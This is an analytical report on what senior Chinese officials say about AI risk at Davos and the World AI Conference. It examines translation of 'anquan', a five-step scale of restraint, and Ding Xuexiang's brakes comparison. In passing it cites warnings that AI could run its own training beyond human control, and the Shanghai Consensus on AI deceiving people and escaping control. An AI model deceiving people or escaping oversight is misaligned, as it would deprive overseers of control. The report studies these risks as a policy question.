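# What senior Chinese officials say about AI risk at international forums

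## Who speaks for China on AI, and what would count as restraint

Since 2023, senior Chinese officials have regularly told foreign audiences that artificial intelligence (AI) poses serious dangers and that people must keep it under control. Xi Jinping, China's leader, proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative that year. Other top leaders have discussed the subject at the World Economic Forum in Davos and at the annual World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Chinese delegates raise it at the United Nations and at international AI summits, and Foreign Ministry spokespersons answer questions about it in Beijing. Xi also spoke about it at his 2026 meetings with US President Donald Trump.

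Foreign governments and researchers study these statements to judge whether China would show restraint, meaning that it would accept a limit on its own AI development or use. This matters because Chinese models are approaching the frontier, as Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group noted in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments from Stanford University. If the United States slowed down alone, a capable competitor would carry on. The speeches are the easiest evidence to obtain, but it is easy to read too much into them, since an official can warn of disaster in one sentence and promise faster development in the next.

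### The speakers

China has a Communist Party hierarchy and a state hierarchy, and the same few people lead both. Seven of them make up the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group. Xi sits on it as the Party's general secretary and is also the country's president. Li Qiang, the premier, runs the government, and Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, is his senior deputy. The other Politburo members rank below the Standing Committee, and most ministers rank below them.

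*China's Forbearance Has Limits* (Godwin and Miller, 2013) ranks Chinese statements by the speaker's office. Statements by the general secretary or president rank highest, followed by those of the premier and the rest of the Standing Committee, then ordinary Politburo members and ministers, then provincial leaders. Foreign Ministry statements have their own ranking. Those made in the name of the whole government rank highest, followed by those in the ministry's name, then a spokesperson's formal statements, then comments at routine briefings. Godwin and Miller were studying threats of war over Taiwan and along China's borders, and nobody has shown that officials follow the same practice when they talk about AI. The order of speakers should still apply, because it follows from their offices.

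Premier Li Qiang's statements are probably a good guide to the government's general line on AI but a poor guide to anything new in it, at least until Xi or a Party document repeats the point. Godwin and Miller expect all leaders to present one agreed position, but Mokry (2023), writing for China Focus, compared the foreign policy statements of the general secretary, the premier, the foreign minister and the government's information office, and found the biggest discrepancies between the premier and everyone else. Xi, as general secretary, has the final say in every policy area. According to Chatham House's *The Chinese foreign minister's press conference showed Beijing is still reticent* (2025), the government also discontinued the premier's yearly news conference in 2024, which left Foreign Minister Wang Yi as the most senior official taking foreign reporters' questions at the annual session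 of the legislature.

As one of the top seven leaders, Ding ranks higher than his title of vice premier suggests. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the group Concordia AI, pointed out that he also heads the Central Science and Technology Commission, the Party body for science policy. AI is therefore part of his own portfolio. Wang is foreign minister and also sits on the Politburo, and the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Minister Wang Yi Meets the Press* (2026) lists his Politburo seat first. A minister or vice minister without such a seat has less standing and mostly presents policy that others have set.

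Chinese Foreign Ministry spokespersons speak far more often than any of these people. Mao Ning is director general of the department that runs the briefings, and Lin Jian and Guo Jiakun are among the deputies. The ministry lists "stating China's foreign policy" among the department's tasks. A spokesperson's answer fairly reflects the position the ministry wants to present that day, but the leadership would be unlikely to use a briefing to announce that China was ready to limit its AI.

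### How the texts come about

Prepared speeches are the most reliable kind of text, because officials draft them in advance and the government publishes them in full. Ding (2025) gave one at Davos, *Keeping to the Right Path of Multilateralism*, and the Foreign Ministry posted the English version the same day. Many people remember the visit for the comparison of AI safety to a car's brakes, but the speech doesn't contain it. Godwin and Miller explain that leaders' words in Chinese state media have passed official vetting, while words that only foreign media report still count but need more caution, because nobody in the Chinese government has checked the wording or the translation. An unscripted remark may be more candid than a prepared speech, but it binds the government less.

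The Chinese Foreign Ministry's published answers to questions look like live speech but are partly edited. Mochtak and Turcsanyi (2021), in *Studying Chinese Foreign Policy Narratives*, collected almost 23,000 question-and-answer pairs from the ministry's briefings between 2002 and 2020. They warn that the ministry sometimes removes or changes passages, so the transcripts show what it wants the public to hear, which may not match what its leaders believe. Radio Free Asia's *Where is Foreign Minister Qin Gang?* reported one such omission in July 2023. Reporters asked ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about Qin, who was then foreign minister and had dropped out of sight. She answered, but the exchange is missing from the ministry's published record. A Taiwanese television station had streamed the whole briefing. A spokesperson may therefore have answered a question about AI even if the official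 transcript doesn't include the answer.

A readout is a government's own summary of a meeting or event, whose writers choose what to include and set the tone. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026) describes a surging tide on the Huangpu River and a group photograph before it gets to Xi's address at that year's WAIC. Readers can still find everything Xi said, because the full speech is public too. After a closed meeting, outsiders may have only the readouts, and each government's will have its own omissions. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, observed in the DigiChina forum that until July 2026 Xi's richest remarks on AI came from the Politburo's closed study sessions, of which outsiders saw only summaries.

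Most foreign readers depend on the official English version. *'Translators and traitors'*, an analysis from the University of Technology Sydney, found that Foreign Ministry translations vary in quality, often rest on edited paraphrases, and sometimes differ from the Chinese because they are meant for different readers. Mochtak and Turcsanyi still used the English transcripts, which they treated as the authoritative version of what China wants the world to hear. That is reasonable for studying diplomacy, but judging what a leader has told his own officials requires the Chinese text.

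### Anquan, development and control

English has two words, safety and security, where Chinese usually has one, *anquan* (安全). Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *anquan* Is the Same"), explains the lost distinction to fellow engineers. Roughly, safety concerns the harm a system does to its surroundings, and security concerns threats from the surroundings to the system. A self-driving car has a safety problem if it misjudges a pedestrian and a security problem if an intruder takes over its software. In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute to focus its work on national security and criminal misuse, but the old and new names are the same in ordinary Chinese.

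So translators have to choose, and their choices vary within a single speech. In Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026), the keynote at that year's WAIC, AI that is *anquan* and controllable becomes "secure and controllable" in one passage. Later, a phrase meaning *anquan*, reliable and controllable becomes "safe, secure and controllable". A count of how often Xi mentions "safety" in English therefore partly reflects the translators' choices. The word can also have a political meaning. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that the Party's political goals remain central to its plans for AI, and that parts of the state's idea of safe AI are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". A Chinese call for AI *anquan* can cover protecting the Party's rule as well as preventing AI from escaping human control.

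Officials rarely use *anquan* alone. They pair it with development in a standard phrase, "development and security" (发展与安全), which calls for a balance between the two. The phrase long predates AI policy and applies well beyond it. In Ding's Davos text, the line "Security and development complement and reinforce each other" is followed by sentences about wars and regional conflicts. Applied to AI, the phrase leaves open which takes priority when the two conflict. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0*, a document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, puts "equal emphasis on development and security" and follows this immediately with "Prioritize the innovative development of AI".

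English versions of Chinese statements can put more emphasis on safety than the originals do. In February 2025, China created a counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes. Its English name is the China AI Safety and Development Association, but its Chinese name puts development first (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Xi's keynote is a stronger example. In Chinese, Xi said that China always gives equal weight to development and *anquan* (发展和安全并重). The official English reads, "China lays great emphasis on safety and security in AI development," which makes him sound more worried about safety than he did in Shanghai.

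"Controllable" (可控) also has several meanings. Officially, it describes AI that stays under human control, and by implication under the state's. Arcesati lists political control, cybersecurity and a preference for domestic technology among the things officials may mean by it. A model that runs on Chinese chips and follows the Party's line could therefore count as controllable even if no one has tested whether it obeys its operators in a crisis.

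"Loss of control" (失控) is narrower and more telling. In AI policy it usually means AI that escapes human direction, and the official Chinese phrase is "forestall loss of control" (防范失控). According to Arcesati, the July 2026 keynote was Xi's first known use of the term for AI in particular. At a Politburo study session that January, he had applied it to future technologies in general. But Arcesati does not think the wording proves that China's leaders share many AI safety researchers' worry that a system may end up with goals its makers never intended.

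### Five steps of restraint

People use "support for AI safety" to describe both a warning about AI and an agreement to stop building it, though the two are very different. The scale below sorts statements by how much the speaker's government would give up. The examples are invented.

| Step | What the government accepts | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Naming a risk | No limit; it describes a danger | "Advanced AI could slip out of human control, and every country should take this seriously." |
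| 2. Agreeing to talk and share information | Some of its time and some openness | "China and the United States will meet twice a year and tell each other about serious AI accidents." |
| 3. Regulating use at home | Limits that it writes, enforces and can repeal by itself | "From January, no company may offer a new model to the Chinese public until it has passed a state test." |
| 4. Accepting agreed international limits | Limits that it shares with others and cannot change alone | "China will sign a treaty that bans AI from launching nuclear weapons, and will be bound by it." |
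| 5. Accepting a conditional slowdown or pause | A halt or delay in its own progress, if others do the same | "If the United States stops training models above an agreed size and lets inspectors confirm it, China will stop too." |

A statement's grade usually depends on its verb. "All countries should" belongs on step 1, however grave the danger described, because, unlike "China will", it commits no particular government to act. Mentioning a higher step in passing does not raise the grade. An official who says that China is willing to discuss international limits has agreed to a discussion, which is step 2.

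The steps do not have to come in order. A government can regulate its own companies tightly while refusing every foreign request for talks. Step 3 needs care because rules on use may not slow development. A state that requires chatbots to label their output or avoid banned political topics limits what companies may offer the public, but leaves them free to train stronger models. Some firm promises do not belong on this scale, even if they cost real money. Offers to train foreign engineers or build data centres abroad spread AI without limiting it.

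### Cheap talk and costly signals

A government that would slow down AI development for the sake of safety and one that never would can both send a minister to a conference to declare that AI must remain under human control. Such a statement is called cheap talk because both governments give up almost nothing by making it, so the audience cannot use it to tell them apart. A costly signal is a statement or act that would be damaging for a sender who did not mean it. In 2023 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied the idea to AI and emphasised that the sender would lose money, reputation or political standing by later going back on its word.

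CSET distinguishes four ways of making a signal costly:

- A government ties its hands when it makes a public commitment that it would be embarrassed to break, such as a vote in an international body or a pledge to test its models.
- It sinks costs when it pays at the start, for instance by building large testing facilities or by requiring licences for algorithms.
- Installment costs fall due later and keep falling due. CSET's examples are continuing verification of AI systems and accounting for the chips in data centres.
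- Reducible costs also come at the start, but the sender can earn them back over time, as with investment in models whose workings people can more easily interpret.

A general remark at a forum contains no deadline or number, so nobody can check whether the speaker keeps to it. The speaker may also have reasons to make it without believing it. Lu points out that as Chinese models catch up, China's leaders have a growing incentive to show foreign audiences that they share their concerns, particularly in markets where China wants its AI adopted. If sincere and insincere speakers would both make the remark, it should not change an observer's view much.

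A warning about AI risk should carry some weight with observers when it comes from Xi. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the 2026 WAIC, described officials on stage using careful language that companies will interpret as policy guidance. Subordinates may turn a leader's phrase into a regulation, and an official who has heard the general secretary warn of loss of control has a reason to act on it. Any constraints that result apply within China, where the foreign audience doesn't see them, and a later rule or budget is better evidence of them than applause in the hall.

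A reciprocal, checkable promise carries far greater burdens and risks. To carry out the promise in the invented sentence on step 5, China would have to let outsiders confirm what its data centres were doing, which would expose commercial and military secrets from the first day. Its companies would lose time and revenue. If inspectors caught it cheating, the United States could resume training at once, and China would lose both the deal and its reputation. A government that did not intend to stop would therefore have good reason not to sign.

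But a government that feels sure its rival will never pause can offer to pause in return at no risk, and still get credit for the offer. A conditional promise carries risk only when the other side could plausibly accept. The terms therefore matter more than the offer itself: which models the pause would cover, who would inspect them, and on what date it would begin.

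## Ding Xuexiang at Davos, January 2025

Ding Xuexiang made his best-known remark about AI while taking questions after his speech to the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos on 21 January 2025. Klaus Schwab, the Forum's founder, asked him how AI and other innovations could better serve humanity. Ding compared developing AI to driving on a motorway, where nobody can press the accelerator with confidence unless the brakes work.

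Ding spoke the day after Donald Trump began his second term. *Ding warns Davos AI can be 'Ali Baba's cave' or Pandora's box*, a South China Morning Post live blog by Bela, Chen and colleagues, described him as the first senior Chinese leader since then to address foreign concerns about China's economy and foreign policy. Eco-Business' *China takes centre stage at Davos, warns against green trade barriers* reported that new trade wars looked likely and that the politicians and executives at Davos were looking to China for answers.

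The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that rivalled the best American ones, on 20 January. Most people outside the field noticed it only the following week, when American technology shares fell sharply. Ding does not mention R1 in any English account of his answer. People who quoted him later knew about it, so his words about acceleration probably carried more weight with them than with his audience at Davos.

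### AI in the prepared address

Ding mentioned AI three times in the address, each time as an opportunity or as something that poorer countries lack. All three mentions came in the third of his four proposals, on finding new sources of growth. He said AI, quantum technology and biomedicine were "flourishing". He also said the AI gap between rich and poor countries was still widening, and called for help with AI infrastructure so that more countries could board "the fast train of digital economic development".

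Ding's fourth proposal, on major global challenges, would have been the natural place for a warning about AI, but he listed climate change, food security and energy security instead. He also left AI out of the second half of the speech, which was about China's own economy.

The meeting's theme, "Collaboration for the Intelligent Age", gave Ding's drafters an opportunity to include a warning about AI, but they presented AI as a matter of growth and fair access. The address is therefore a better guide than the question session to what the leadership had planned to tell Davos about AI. The Forum's transcript, Ding's *Davos 2025* (2025), includes the address but omits the questions that followed.

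Even so, the answer seems deliberate. Ding probably had notes, because he gave figures and ended with a matched pair of images, and the Chinese government published its own account the next day.

### The answer to Schwab

*Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (2025), the official English readout from the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, paraphrases Ding's remarks. He begins with the benefits, calling AI a revolutionary change and describing China's scientific cooperation with more than 160 countries and regions, which he says should keep innovation from becoming a game for the rich. He then says that AI may also become "a source of risks", so China tries to balance development and security, which is its standard formula.

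Ding next makes the comparison with driving, then says China wants AI for economic transition, modernisation and a better life for 1.4 billion people. He adds that China "will not blindly follow others' practices or engage in excessive international competition", and that it already has robust regulation and is confident it can manage the technology well.

Ding drew no red lines for AI and did not specify how it might do harm. He does not mention systems that escape human control, or terrorists who use AI to build weapons, in any of the English accounts. Premier Li Qiang had been more definite at Davos a year earlier, also in reply to a question after his speech. He said that humans must control machines, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #9*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025), a review of the previous year, summarised Li's position as a red line.

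The danger Ding described was competition between countries. He said that if it became disorderly, it would turn into a "gray rhino", a term for a likely and obvious threat that people neglect. AI Safety in China noted that nobody at his level had previously used either "gray rhino" or "disorderly competition" about the international contest over AI.

Ding's warning sounds more urgent in C-SPAN's video of the session than in the readout. In the readout, countries might "descend into" such competition if left to themselves. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American research institute that wants an international halt to the building of superhuman AI, quotes the video, where Ding warns against allowing "this reckless competition among countries to continue", as if it had already begun. The video's clumsy English suggests that a live interpreter was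 translating as Ding spoke, while the readout has the wording that the government chose to publish.

To address the risks, Ding proposed giving the United Nations a central role. He said it had decades of useful experience with nuclear and biological dangers, and that all countries should work out strong rules for AI together. He said these rules would make AI "Ali Baba's treasure cave" rather than "Pandora's box".

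Following the nuclear precedent could mean strict oversight, since inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit civilian nuclear sites around the world. But Ding did not say whether he wanted inspectors in data centres or what the rules should forbid. Negotiations among all UN members would probably take years, and his proposal would not restrict anyone until they ended.

### The remark in translation

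State media did not treat the brakes as the main point of Ding's answer. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier urges tech innovations for global benefit* (2025) includes the gray rhino, the treasure cave and Pandora's box but omits the driving comparison. Cao's *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (2025), published in the state newspaper China Daily, includes it. The newsletter Geopolitechs has another version, in a text it labels a transcript although parts are in the third person. The table compares four English versions of the sentence about brakes.

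| Version | What is wrong with the brakes | What the driver cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai | The driver "is not sure the brake is functional" | "feel safe to step on the gas pedal" |
| Geopolitechs | They are "not well controlled" | "confidently step on the accelerator" |
| Cao | The driver lacks "control over the brakes system" | "confidently press the accelerator" |
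| AI Safety in China | They are not "under control" | "step on the accelerator with confidence" |

Three of the four translations refer to control, so Ding's Chinese sentence probably contained a word for it. The official translator seems to have replaced it with a more natural English phrase for brakes. This slightly changes the argument, because a driver who "is not sure" about the brakes lacks knowledge, and the obvious remedy is to test them before speeding up. An advocate of safety testing could rely heavily on that wording, but the other three translations don't support it. In all four, the driver loses the confidence to accelerate.

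The two English versions differ more on a phrase just before the comparison. In the official readout, China "strives to keep innovation from going astray", while in the Geopolitechs version it ensures the "right degree" of innovation. A government that believes there can be too much innovation has a reason to limit it, whereas one that worries about its direction may only want to steer it. The quotation marks around "right degree" suggest a literal translation, perhaps of the Chinese word *du* (度), meaning degree or proper measure. The English texts do not settle which version is closer to what Ding said. Even if he meant an amount, he did not say how much innovation would be too much.

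Translations again differ on whether *anquan* means "safety" or "security". The official readout refers to the UN's experience with "nuclear safety and biosecurity", Geopolitechs has "nuclear and biological security", and Concordia AI's review has "nuclear security and biosafety". The readout describes a balance between development and security, while Cao writes that AI development must "balance safety with progress". As with Xi's keynote in 2026, the freer English sounds more like a statement about AI safety than the official wording does.

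### A promise to wait, or a reason to speed up

Taken literally, Ding's sentence means that a driver with unreliable brakes cannot accelerate with confidence. It does not rule out accelerating without confidence, so a listener has to add an assumption to derive a policy from it.

One possible addition is a promise that China will not speed up until its safeguards work. To keep it, somebody would have to decide what counts as working brakes for an AI system (for instance, that its developers can always stop and correct it), test for them, and hold back the next model if the test failed. In January 2025 no developer in any country could show that its methods would keep a much more capable system under control, so a government that meant the promise would have had to slow down almost at once.

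The sentence can also be read as a claim that a country with good safeguards can go faster than one without them. This makes some sense. Railways could run faster trains once air brakes could stop them. Businesses may adopt AI sooner if they trust it, and a bad accident could set a whole industry back. But on this reading safeguards matter because they allow speed, and a government that valued them only for that reason would have little reason to make them stronger than its plans for acceleration required.

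The rest of the answer favours the claim about speed. Ding moved directly from the brakes to the economic growth that China wants from AI. He then said that China had robust regulation and was confident it could manage the technology. Even if the remark was a promise to wait until the brakes worked, his answer implied that they already did. China did have a registration process for chatbots, which Concordia AI likens to a licensing regime, but it applies only to models offered to the public. AI Safety in China likewise introduces the remark as a rejection of the idea that development and safety contradict each other.

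Ding's remarks on competition are the best evidence of a promise to wait. A country that fears a race has a reason to develop AI more slowly, and "China will not" is a firmer commitment than "all countries should". But Ding did not define "excessive", and any government can apply the word to its rival's behaviour and not to its own. AI Safety in China observed that the warning fitted China's existing criticism of US export controls, which restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

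The comparison also fits poorly with Ding's warning about disorderly competition, because it involves only one car. If several drivers are racing, better brakes may let them all go faster, which would worsen the race he warned about. A speed limit for everyone would help. The closest thing to one in his answer is the call for UN rules, and he did not say that those rules should slow anyone down.

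Under either interpretation, Ding made no commitment that outsiders could check. He named no level of capability at which China would pause development to check its safeguards. He gave no date for new safeguards or for the UN rules, and he assigned no duties to any Chinese company or ministry.

On the five-step scale, the remark about brakes therefore belongs on step 1. The passage about the UN is harder to grade because the answer depends on the version. In the readout, Ding says "it is important" to support the UN and write rules, which is step 1 because it is advice to everyone. In the C-SPAN version, he says "We stand ready" to take part in discussing the rules, which is an offer to talk and so belongs on step 2.

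Step 2 is the fairer grade for the whole answer, but the offer was not new. China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 had already supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI. When asked the other question, how to prevent a divided world, Ding cited a Chinese saying that people's words and actions show what they are, according to the Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai's *Ding Xuexiang on Improving Global Governance and Safeguarding the International Order* (2025). His answer about AI did not commit China to any new action by which it could be judged.

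### How others have used the remark

Analysts differed within weeks over whether Ding had said anything new. The consultancy Trivium China thought he had not, and titled its analysis *Ding Xuexiang reiterates China's AI positions at Davos* (2025). It took his implied message to be that China is not like the United States on AI policy. AI Safety in China accepted that much of Ding's answer was familiar but still saw "a heightened sense of concern". It pointed out that top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and that when they had used the term about finance, government action had tended to accompany it.

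The two views are compatible, since Ding used new vocabulary for an old policy. However, the comparison with finance is weak evidence that action would follow. China's government can order its own banks to take fewer risks, but it cannot end a competition between countries by itself.

People who quote Ding's answer often leave out the parts that complicate it. In its review of 2024, which also covered Davos, Concordia AI wrote that Ding "compared the need for AI safety measures to brakes on a car". This is accurate, but it omits his mention of the accelerator, without which the comparison sounds like a call to slow down.

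Brian Tse, the founder of Concordia AI, kept both the brake and the accelerator from Ding's remark in *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.*, an opinion article for Time later in 2025. In it, he urged Americans to stop using China as an excuse for neglecting safety. His lesson from the remark, that "true speed requires control", fits the context at Davos. He also wrote that for Chinese leaders safety "isn't a constraint; it's a prerequisite". But a prerequisite does constrain anyone who has not yet met it, so this wording comes closer to a promise to wait. Tse did not mention Ding's confidence that China's regulation was already good enough, but his case doesn't depend on Ding's remark because he also cites Chinese rules and enforcement, which are stronger evidence.

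The April 2026 version of MIRI's memo puts Ding first in a list of statements that it presents as showing a desire to coordinate on AI. It quotes his words on reckless competition and UN rules, which is a sensible choice for a group that wants an international agreement, because those words contain the offer to talk. But it omits his remark about brakes and the passages about economic growth and China's confidence in its own regulation, so readers see that the government is alarmed by a race but not that it also expects to benefit from going faster. By July, MIRI had moved Ding to second place, behind Xi's warning about loss of control.

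Ding's emphasis has varied with his audience. At a summit on China's digital development in Fuzhou in April 2026, he stressed both self-reliance in AI and open international cooperation, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation* (2026). That July, Xi used a newer image of speed, a galloping steed. In October, Ding discussed AI in Beijing with foreign executives and academics who advise Tsinghua University's business school, including Tim Cook, long the head of Apple. Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026) reports that he stressed the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI, but does not mention brakes. He also welcomed the visitors' support for the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China had proposed in 2025.

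## Li Qiang at the World AI Conference, 2024 and 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 4 July 2024 and 26 July 2025. Ding talked about AI's risks at Davos because he was asked, but Li gave prepared speeches on AI, so officials had to decide in advance how much he would say about its dangers. The official summary of the 2024 speech has one sentence on the dangers, and the 2025 summary has two. Most of the rest is about spreading AI more widely, and in 2025 Li proposed an international organisation to help do this.

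No official of Li's rank had attended the conference before 2024, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI's staff, who attended the 2025 address, reported that the government did not publish the full remarks, which went deeper into some topics than the official summary. Foreign reporters also quoted passages that the summary leaves out. The summaries therefore show how much attention the government wanted each topic to get, which may differ from how long Li spent on it.

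### The 2024 address

In *Li Qiang Attends and Addresses the Opening Ceremony of 2024 World AI Conference* (2024), the official English summary from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Li starts with a letter that Xi sent to the first conference in 2018 about the momentum AI was giving the economy. He then discusses new technologies, business models and applications before he turns to the dangers, which take up 22 of the summary's more than 400 words. He says AI "faces a series of new challenges" in law, security, employment and ethics.

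"Faces" is an odd verb because it makes the law and people's worries about their jobs sound like obstacles to AI. China Daily's *China urges consensus on global AI governance* (2024) instead refers to challenges that AI "poses", which sounds more like a warning, but neither version describes what might go wrong.

Li then lists China's contributions to AI governance. The newest was a resolution on helping countries build up their AI capacity, which the UN General Assembly had adopted three days earlier with more than 140 co-sponsors. He says that the rapid development of AI "urgently requires" all countries to hold discussions and build consensus, and he makes three suggestions:

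- Countries should innovate together, through joint research, data flows across borders, free trade in equipment and stable supply chains.
- They should spread the benefits by helping developing countries and by offering cheap AI services to small firms and the public.
- They should govern AI together. That means aligning their rules and technical standards and setting up an international mechanism open to every country, so that AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

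Free trade in equipment would benefit China in particular, because US export controls on chips are the main limit a foreign government has placed on Chinese AI. The suggestion on governance is the only one that deals with safe AI, and it contains no test, deadline or forbidden use. Li mentioned safety at the end of his remarks, in a list of other topics. Xiaomeng Lu observed in the DigiChina forum that Chinese leaders used to leave safety until the end or give it "a dutiful nod" in such a list.

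### The 2025 address

Geopolitechs (2025) translated the official summary of the second address. Li again begins by citing Xi, who had said on a visit to Shanghai that April that AI was close to "explosive growth". He describes progress in language models, in models that also handle images and sound, and in robots, and he calls AI a new engine of economic growth. The two sentences on risk follow. Li then suggests that countries share existing AI, develop more advanced AI together and govern it together, and he ends with the proposed organisation.

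In one of his sentences on risk, Li says that however technology changes, it "must remain a tool to be harnessed and controlled by humans", in the wording of Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for early formation of global AI governance framework* (2025). Geopolitechs has "should" instead of "must". Li had said much the same at Davos in January 2024, and he still didn't say who was responsible for keeping AI under control or how they would do it.

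The summary names no specific danger, but reporters in Shanghai heard several. China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025) lists "machine hallucinations, deep fakes and AI proliferation". A Bloomberg report, which the South African site TechCentral republished in full, lists job losses and economic upheaval. Existing products can cause most of these harms. China Daily doesn't explain "proliferation", but it might mean that dangerous capabilities will reach more people. If Li meant that, releasing more open-source AI, as he promised in the same speech, would make the problem worse because anyone can download and adapt it.

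In these reports, Li does not discuss AI escaping human control, beyond the general line about tools. Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed the Politburo on AI in April, was much more direct at the same conference. He warned that once AI ran its own training it could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control", Concordia AI reported. Outsiders don't know whether he told the Politburo the same thing, but the leadership had at least consulted someone with this worry.

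The other sentence on risk attracted more attention. AFP's report, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn published as *China urges global consensus on balancing AI development, security* (2025), quotes Li as saying that how to balance development and security "urgently requires further consensus from the entire society". AFP used stronger language in its opening line, writing that Li "warned" that development "must be weighed against the security risks". Li described reaching agreement as urgent, but he did not say whether development or security should take priority, or that anyone should act before agreement was reached.

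Li had also used the word "urgently" in 2024, when he wanted countries to discuss opportunities and challenges in general. In 2025 he applied it to the balance between development and security, which is a small move towards safety. Ding had sounded confident at Davos that China's regulation could manage AI, whereas Li treated the right balance as an open question. Still, a call for consensus is easy for a government to make, and one that does not want to act can wait for consensus indefinitely.

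### The "exclusive game"

Li also warned that too few people would have access to AI. In Bloomberg's version, he said that a few countries and companies held most of the key resources and capabilities, and that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into "an exclusive game for a small number of countries and enterprises". AFP translated the last phrase as "the preserve of a few countries and a few enterprises".

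This became the best-known line of the address, but it is missing from both the official summary and Xinhua's English report. Although remarks reported only by foreign media usually call for caution, Li almost certainly made this one, because several news agencies reported it in different translations. The government may have left it out because it was a thinly disguised complaint about the United States.

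Li listed a shortage of chips and restrictions on the exchange of talent among the obstacles to AI, but did not name the United States. Reuters' *China proposes new global AI cooperation organisation* (2025) interpreted his remarks as a reference to Washington's efforts to hold back Chinese AI. Li proposed openness as the solution and said China would share its experience and products, especially with the Global South, a loose term for developing countries.

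If the danger is that too few countries have AI, restraint would not help, and the solution is more AI in more places. The argument could also make it harder to agree on limits, because a treaty that capped the supply of advanced chips, or allowed only a few approved developers to train the most powerful models, would look a lot like the "controls and restrictions" that Li was attacking. But he was objecting to limits that some countries impose on others. A limit that applied equally to everyone would not create a monopoly, and Li neither ruled one out nor proposed one.

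### What the new organisation was for

Li announced the organisation in one sentence, on the day the conference released a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Xinhua's *Chinese government proposes creation of global AI cooperation organization* (2025) attributes the details to unnamed officials and other people involved, whom it calls "sources". They said the organisation would probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. They also said it would help countries cooperate on innovation and "fully unleash the unlimited potential of AI", help developing countries build up their skills and industries, and bring national strategies, rules and technical standards closer together until they gradually formed a global framework.

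Limiting AI development was not among these tasks. The work on rules comes closest, since an organisation that writes common standards could later add limits to them. But the sources said the framework would need broad consensus and "full respect for the differences in policies and practices among countries". China Daily's Chinese-language announcement adds respect for national sovereignty. A government could cite any of these principles to reject a proposed limit it disliked.

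In Chinese, the headings of the organisation's three goals are identical to those of Li's three suggestions from 2024, as given in a China Daily editorial on the earlier address. Under the governance heading, however, the purpose of common rules changed from making AI safe, reliable and controllable in 2024 to keeping it developing in the direction of human progress in 2025. The 2025 text uses none of the three earlier adjectives. One short announcement is limited evidence, but its drafters evidently did not see safety as the feature to promote.

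Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu explained the proposal that day to representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Korea and Germany. He called it a practical response to the Global South and a way to "bridge the AI gap", according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* (2025). The published summary of his remarks does not mention danger.

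The day before Li spoke, a group of leading Chinese and foreign scientists in Shanghai proposed a different kind of international organisation. Their statement, the Shanghai Consensus, addressed the risk that AI might deceive people and escape their control. It called for red lines for AI that countries could verify, and for an international body that would bring national safety agencies together, share information about risks and standardise testing. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to invent modern AI, and Andrew Yao, one of China's most eminent computer scientists. Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party secretary and a member of the Politburo, had met Hinton and Yao just before the conference, so officials had the chance to hear about this proposal.

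In *China's Pivot on Global AI*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Basu (2026) expects China to use its organisation, WAICO, to build agreement among members and then coordinate their positions at the UN. On that view, WAICO would increase China's influence over AI rules without requiring concessions from China. Basu also found that the proposal gave few administrative details. China has since carried it out, and the Shanghai government reported that 29 countries signed the founding agreement in July 2026.

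### Three days after the American plan

The Trump administration published *Winning the AI Race: America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025, three days before Li's second address. It aims to speed up innovation, build AI infrastructure in the United States and sell American AI abroad. Trump promised to "remove red tape and onerous regulation". According to the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of the dueling US and Chinese AI action plans*, a collection of expert comments, the United States would offer other countries complete packages of AI technology, enforce its chip controls more strictly, press allies to adopt similar controls and counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies. Basu says the plan's diplomacy amounts to little more than countering Chinese influence in those bodies.

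News agencies presented Li's address as part of a contest with the United States. Reuters wrote that China was "positioning itself as an alternative to the U.S.", while AFP noted that Li spoke "just days after" Trump had announced an "aggressive low-regulation strategy". Bloomberg's *China Premier Warns of AI 'Monopoly' as US Effort Quickens* (2025) makes the same connection in its headline. The comparison came from reporters. Li does not refer to Trump's strategy in any of these accounts, and another Reuters report (2025) covers the address without mentioning the strategy.

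George Chen of The Asia Group, a Washington consultancy, attended the conference and was widely quoted on its timing. "The two camps are now being formed," he told CNBC in a report carried by GDN Online. In AFP's report in the Taipei Times (2025), he counted "at least three" camps, with the European Union as the third because it prefers to regulate AI through legislation. He also saw a "clear contrast" between Li's address and Trump's "America First" approach.

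Graham Brookie of the Atlantic Council went further and wrote that the closeness of the two announcements was "no coincidence". That is possible, but the two countries' existing schedules could also explain the timing. The 2024 conference had also been in July, and in January 2025 Trump had ordered his officials to produce a plan within 180 days, which put the deadline in late July. The Chinese Foreign Ministry (2025) did not announce that Li would attend until 24 July, the day after the American plan came out, but he had also opened the 2024 conference.

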